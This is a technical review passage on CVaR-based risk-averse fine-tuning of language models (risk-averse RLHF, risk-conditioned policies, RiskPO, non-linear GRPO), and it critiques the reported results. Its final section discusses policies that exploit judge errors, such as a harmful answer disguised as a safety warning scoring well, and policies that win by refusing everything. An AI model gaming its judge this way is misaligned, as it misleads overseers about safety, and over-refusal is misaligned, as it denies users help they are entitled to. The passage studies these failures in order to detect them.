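*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applies CeSoR's gradually shrinking tail to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training a language model against a reward model. The resulting method is called risk-averse RLHF.

1. Fine-tune the model on good examples, so that it can already produce some acceptable text.
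2. For the first few updates, train on whole batches, with one response to each prompt.
3. Then drop the highest-return episodes, keeping a steadily smaller share of each batch until only the worst fraction α remains.

One setting trains on full batches for the first 30 updates, then reduces the share of each batch it uses until it reaches its target of α = 0.2 after 95% of training. In a run of 1,000 updates, it would train on the worst 60% of the batch at update 490 and on the worst 20% from update 950.

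Chaudhary and colleagues' method weights returns differently from the CVaR policy gradient. In the earlier example with a quantile of 6, the CVaR gradient gave returns of 1, 4 and 6 weights of −5, −2 and 0. Their method uses PPO, a standard algorithm that compares each return with a second network's prediction, and trains that network on the same low-return episodes. If the network always predicted the average of those three returns, 3.67, the weights would be about −2.67, +0.33 and +2.33, so training would make the least bad responses more common. Because hard prompts tend to fill the tail, the method is probably closer to ordinary RLHF on increasingly hard prompts than to true CVaR training.

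### Worst prompts and worst outputs

GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone and online comments without toxicity, even when the opening was hostile. The table gives average scores on the hardest openings, with standard deviations across three training runs in brackets.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, sentiment | −1.16 (0.37) | −0.44 (0.51) |
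| Jigsaw comments, non-toxicity | 1.69 (0.03) | 2.06 (0.06) |
| RealToxicityPrompts, non-toxicity | 2.56 (0.08) | 2.83 (0.05) |

The evidence is stronger for toxicity than for sentiment. The two toxicity gains are about ten and five standard errors. The sentiment gain is larger in points but only about two standard errors, just short of significance in a one-sided 5% test with so few runs. In a single run with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, the sentiment score on the hardest openings rose from −1.51 to −1.11.

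Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a fixed sample of text, rose from 44.3 to 47.4 on the film reviews. Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and the perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Part of the gain may therefore come from moving further from the starting model, which ordinary RLHF could also do with a weaker KL penalty. Comparing the two methods at equal perplexity would show how much of the gain comes from this movement.

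Chaudhary and colleagues selected the hardest openings by scoring the openings themselves, using a cutoff sentiment score of −2.5 for film reviews. They then averaged over the continuations, so the scores in the table are not CVaRs.

An average over hard prompts can rise while the worst outputs get worse. Suppose 10% of prompts are hard. Before training, every answer to a hard prompt scores 4 and every other answer scores 8. After training, half of the answers to hard prompts score 9 and half score 1. The hard-prompt average rises from 4 to 5, but the 5% CVaR of all outputs falls from 4 to 1. A hard-prompt average also leaves out very bad answers to prompts that look harmless.

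### The tail level as an input

Liu and colleagues train on the CVaR of each prompt's responses, sampling 32 responses per prompt. Instead of sorting them, they use the learned threshold η described earlier. Leaving out the KL penalty, a response with score r gets the weight

η − (η − r)₊ / α

With α = 0.2 and a threshold of 6, a response that scores 6 or more gets a weight of 6, one that scores 4 gets −4, and one that scores 1 gets −19. Subtracting 6 from each weight leaves 0, −10 and −25, which are the CVaR gradient's weights divided by α. The threshold rises one step for each response above it and falls four steps for each response below it, so it settles where a fifth of the responses score below it. One network predicts the threshold for all prompts, so it can learn from many updates instead of relying on 32 responses to a single prompt.

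The policy also takes α as an input, so a user can choose the degree of caution without retraining. Liu and colleagues added five sets of small adjustments to the model's attention layers, and a small network mixes them according to α. On their smallest model, this adds about 1% to the parameters and 8% to the training time. They trained at α levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested at the levels in between.

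Most of the results come from Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The evaluation on Safe-RLHF, a set of prompts covering 19 categories of harm, used 64 sampled responses per prompt and the average of the lowest 20% or 80% of their scores. The baselines were policies trained at one fixed level using risk-averse RLHF.

| Policy | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 |
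| Fixed at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fixed at α = 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 |
| Fixed at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Risk-conditioned, with α set to the tested level | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The gap between 5.57 and 8.54 looks like strong support for tail training, since α = 0.9 is the closest setting here to training on the mean. But the policy fixed at α = 0.1 does almost as well as the risk-conditioned model at both levels, with differences well within the standard deviation of about 0.2, and it also beats the α = 0.9 policy on the worst 80%. The score measures only harm, so caution has no visible downside on this test and nobody would have a reason to choose a higher α. A test that also scored helpfulness would show whether the adjustable input is useful.

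The input changes the model's behaviour. With the evaluation fixed at the worst 20%, raising the input from 0.16 to 0.46 lowered the score from 8.55 to 6.12.

Some of the published numbers are hard to explain. All 20 Safe-RLHF results for the fixed-level policies are exactly 0.05 higher on Pythia-2.8B than on Pythia-70M, and all are 0.11 or 0.12 higher on Llama 3.1 8B than on Pythia-70M. Separate training runs don't normally differ by a constant, especially when repeated runs of the same method vary by 0.2.

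The film-review results have another problem, because the score is a probability and can't exceed 1. For the policy fixed at α = 0.9, the reported averages are 0.69 for the lowest 39 of 64 responses and 0.89 for the lowest 52. The 13 responses in between would have to average 1.49, so the two figures can't describe the same policy. Until someone explains or reproduces these results, they are weak evidence for the method, and the larger models add little independent confirmation.

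On Safe-RLHF, the same cost model supplied the training reward and the scores in the table. As a check, Liu and colleagues had a different model, Gemma 4 31B, rate responses for safety from 0 to 10. At α = 0.2, the policy fixed at 0.1 won 41.5% of its comparisons with the risk-conditioned model, and a policy trained specifically for 0.2 won 56.4%. This suggests that the risk-conditioned model's scores don't depend entirely on the original cost model. But they left out the α = 0.9 policy, so the check doesn't test the largest gap in the table, and they reported win rates instead of tail scores.

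### RiskPO and hard questions

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applied a quantile-based objective to reasoning tasks, mainly mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The usual method for such tasks, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to each question and weights each answer by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If all the answers are wrong, every weight is zero.

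RiskPO combines five questions into a bundle, with one answer to each, and gives the bundle a score from 0 to 5. With ten answers per question, this makes ten bundles that use each answer once. The algorithm keeps running estimates of the 20% and 80% quantiles of bundle scores and adjusts them slightly after each batch. The objective ignores the part of the distribution above the 80% quantile and gives the part below the 20% quantile one and a half times the normal weight. If the two quantiles are 1 and 4, the weights are:

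| Correct answers in the bundle | Weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | −4.5 |
| 1 | −3 |
| 2 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 |

All five answers in a bundle get the same weight. No bundle has a positive weight, so training makes good answers more likely only by making bad ones less likely.

Ren and colleagues argue that bundling avoids the zero gradient on difficult questions, but this holds only within a single batch. Ten wrong answers to the same question usually end up in bundles with different scores only because of the other four questions in each bundle. Averaged over many batches, every wrong answer gets the same weight, so a question that the policy never answers correctly gives no useful signal on average. The negative weights still push the policy away from the answers it has just tried, which may encourage it to explore. RiskPO's outputs did stay more varied than GRPO's during training.

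Across six sets of difficult mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 46.7% correct when trained with RiskPO, 40.4% with GRPO and 43.9% with DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Two of the sets have only 30 problems each, and RiskPO beat DAPO by one problem on one of them and two on the other. On the four larger sets, RiskPO led DAPO by an average of 1.7 percentage points and GRPO by 2.7.

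In a separate test on easier mathematics, RiskPO averaged 68.3% with bundles of five, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Without bundling, it averaged 65.8%, slightly worse than GRPO. Tail weighting alone therefore did not help when the rewards were only right or wrong, as we would expect from the earlier result that CVaR adds little to a pass-or-fail score. With bundles but without the extra weight on the lowest scores, RiskPO averaged 67.2%.

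These results show that a language model can learn from a tail-weighted objective without losing average performance. During training, RiskPO and GRPO had almost the same average reward, but RiskPO did better in the lower tail of bundle scores. A low score marks a set of questions that the model can't yet solve, so giving it extra weight works like extra practice. The checker is also rarely wrong about a mathematics answer. Neither point applies to a chatbot that usually answers medication questions well but occasionally recommends a dangerous dose.

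Bundling itself would be a poor choice for safety training because it rewards answers by their combined score. With judge scores from 1 to 10, a bundle of one answer that scores 1 and four that score 8 totals 33, while a bundle of five mediocre answers that each score 6 totals 30. Training would therefore favor the bundle that contains the severe failure. That failure would also lower the reward for the four good answers.

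### Non-linear GRPO

GRPO needs a reward for each response, but CVaR is a property of a whole distribution. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces each response's reward with the rate at which the objective would change if the policy moved a little probability to that response. The algorithm estimates this rate from the sampled group and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged.

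They designed the method for models whose outputs will go through best-of-N selection, and their experiments concern that use. They also name CVaR as an objective that the method covers. The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gives its substitute reward, apart from a constant:

−(q − r)₊ / α

Here q is the α-quantile and r is the response's score. This is again the weight in the CVaR gradient, so non-linear GRPO is a convenient way to add CVaR to existing training software.

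Takakura and colleagues prove that their method converges when the objective is concave, meaning that a mixture of two policies scores at least as well as the average of their separate scores. CVaR has the opposite property, as the earlier mixture of models F and G showed, so the proof doesn't cover it. The algorithm may still work for CVaR in practice.

### The worst 10% of eight responses

Takakura and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt, the default in the software library they use. The worst 10% of eight responses is 0.8 of a response, so the estimated CVaR for a prompt is its lowest score. There is a 0.9⁸ ≈ 43% chance that none of the eight belongs to the worst 10% of what the policy would write for that prompt.

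The estimated 10% quantile of eight scores is the lowest score, so no response can fall below it. All eight substitute rewards are therefore zero, and the policy gets no training signal from any group, however bad its worst response. A group needs at least 11 responses before one can fall below its estimated 10% quantile, and at least 21 for the 5% quantile.

An algorithm that penalised the lowest-scoring response in each group of eight would raise the expected minimum of eight responses, which is a different objective from the 10% CVaR. In 43% of groups, that response would lie outside the worst 10% of responses.

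Pooling responses across prompts puts more of them in the tail. A batch of 64 prompts with eight responses each has 512 responses, so its worst 10% contains about 51. But optimizing the pooled tail is a different objective from optimizing each prompt's tail, and with most reward models it requires the per-prompt reference values described earlier.

The alternative is to estimate each prompt's quantile from data on other prompts and earlier updates, as the threshold network of Liu and colleagues does. RiskPO's running estimates do something similar for a single pool of bundle scores. With an accurate threshold and continuous scores, 57% of groups of eight responses contain at least one from the worst 10%, and the other groups correctly contribute nothing. But if the estimated threshold for a prompt is too low, training ignores some of that prompt's bad responses.

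GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also remove information about how far a response falls below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 6 and one response out of eight falls below it. After the division, that response has a weight of −2.65 and the other seven have weights of +0.38, whether the low response scored 1 or 5.9. Dividing by one number for the whole batch, or not dividing at all, would preserve the information about severity.

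### Better answers or a misled judge

Raising the lowest scores helps users only if the answers also improve. Some of the lowest scores are judge errors, so the policy may learn to avoid answers the judge scores low instead of harmful answers.

In one published example from the film-review task, the opening called the film awful and its plot stupid. The ordinary RLHF model's continuation scored −1.50, while the risk-averse model's continuation called the acting fantastic and scored +0.69. The task was to produce positive text, so the risk-averse model did what Chaudhary and colleagues trained it to do, but the resulting review is incoherent.

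Liu and colleagues present four replies to someone who wants to poison their boss. All four refuse, yet their scores are 4.53, 2.75, 1.51 and −2.29. The lowest score is reasonable, because that reply adds that a licensed professional should supervise any attempt. But the reply that scored 2.75 suggests asking the boss for help, while the reply that scored 1.51 is shorter and more sensible. Training on such scores could reward longer refusals without making them safer, though a few selected examples can't show how often this happens.

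In one respect, CVaR training should exploit the judge's mistakes less than training on the mean does, but this advantage can disappear as the policy improves. Suppose the tail cutoff for a prompt is 6, a refusal scores 6, and a harmful answer disguised as a safety warning scores 8 by mistake. Training on the mean favours the disguised answer by two points. CVaR training gives both answers the same weight because it ignores how far a score is above the cutoff. As the policy improves, the cutoff rises. Once it passes 6, only the refusal is in the tail, so CVaR training also favours the disguised answer.

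Liu and colleagues could get better evidence from the Gemma check with almost no extra work by reporting the CVaR of Gemma's existing 0-to-10 ratings instead of win rates. They also suggest having people score several responses to each prompt and averaging the worst scores, which would be a stronger test.

A full experiment would train two policies from the same starting model with the same judge, one on the mean and one on CVaR, and compare them at the same KL divergence from that model. Human raters and a judge from another company would then grade both policies' answers with the policy labels hidden. If the CVaR policy has the better tail only under the training judge, its apparent advantage comes from exploiting that judge. If it also has the better tail under the other graders, the improvement is probably real. The graders should rate helpfulness too, since a policy that refuses everything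 could otherwise win. They should also read a random sample of high-scoring outputs, because some severe answers may now score well.

In such an experiment, human raters would have to read about 19,000 responses from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of severe outcomes from 0.2% to 0.1%. Using only prompts on which the starting model fails 2% of the time would reduce this to about 1,900, if training also halves that rate.
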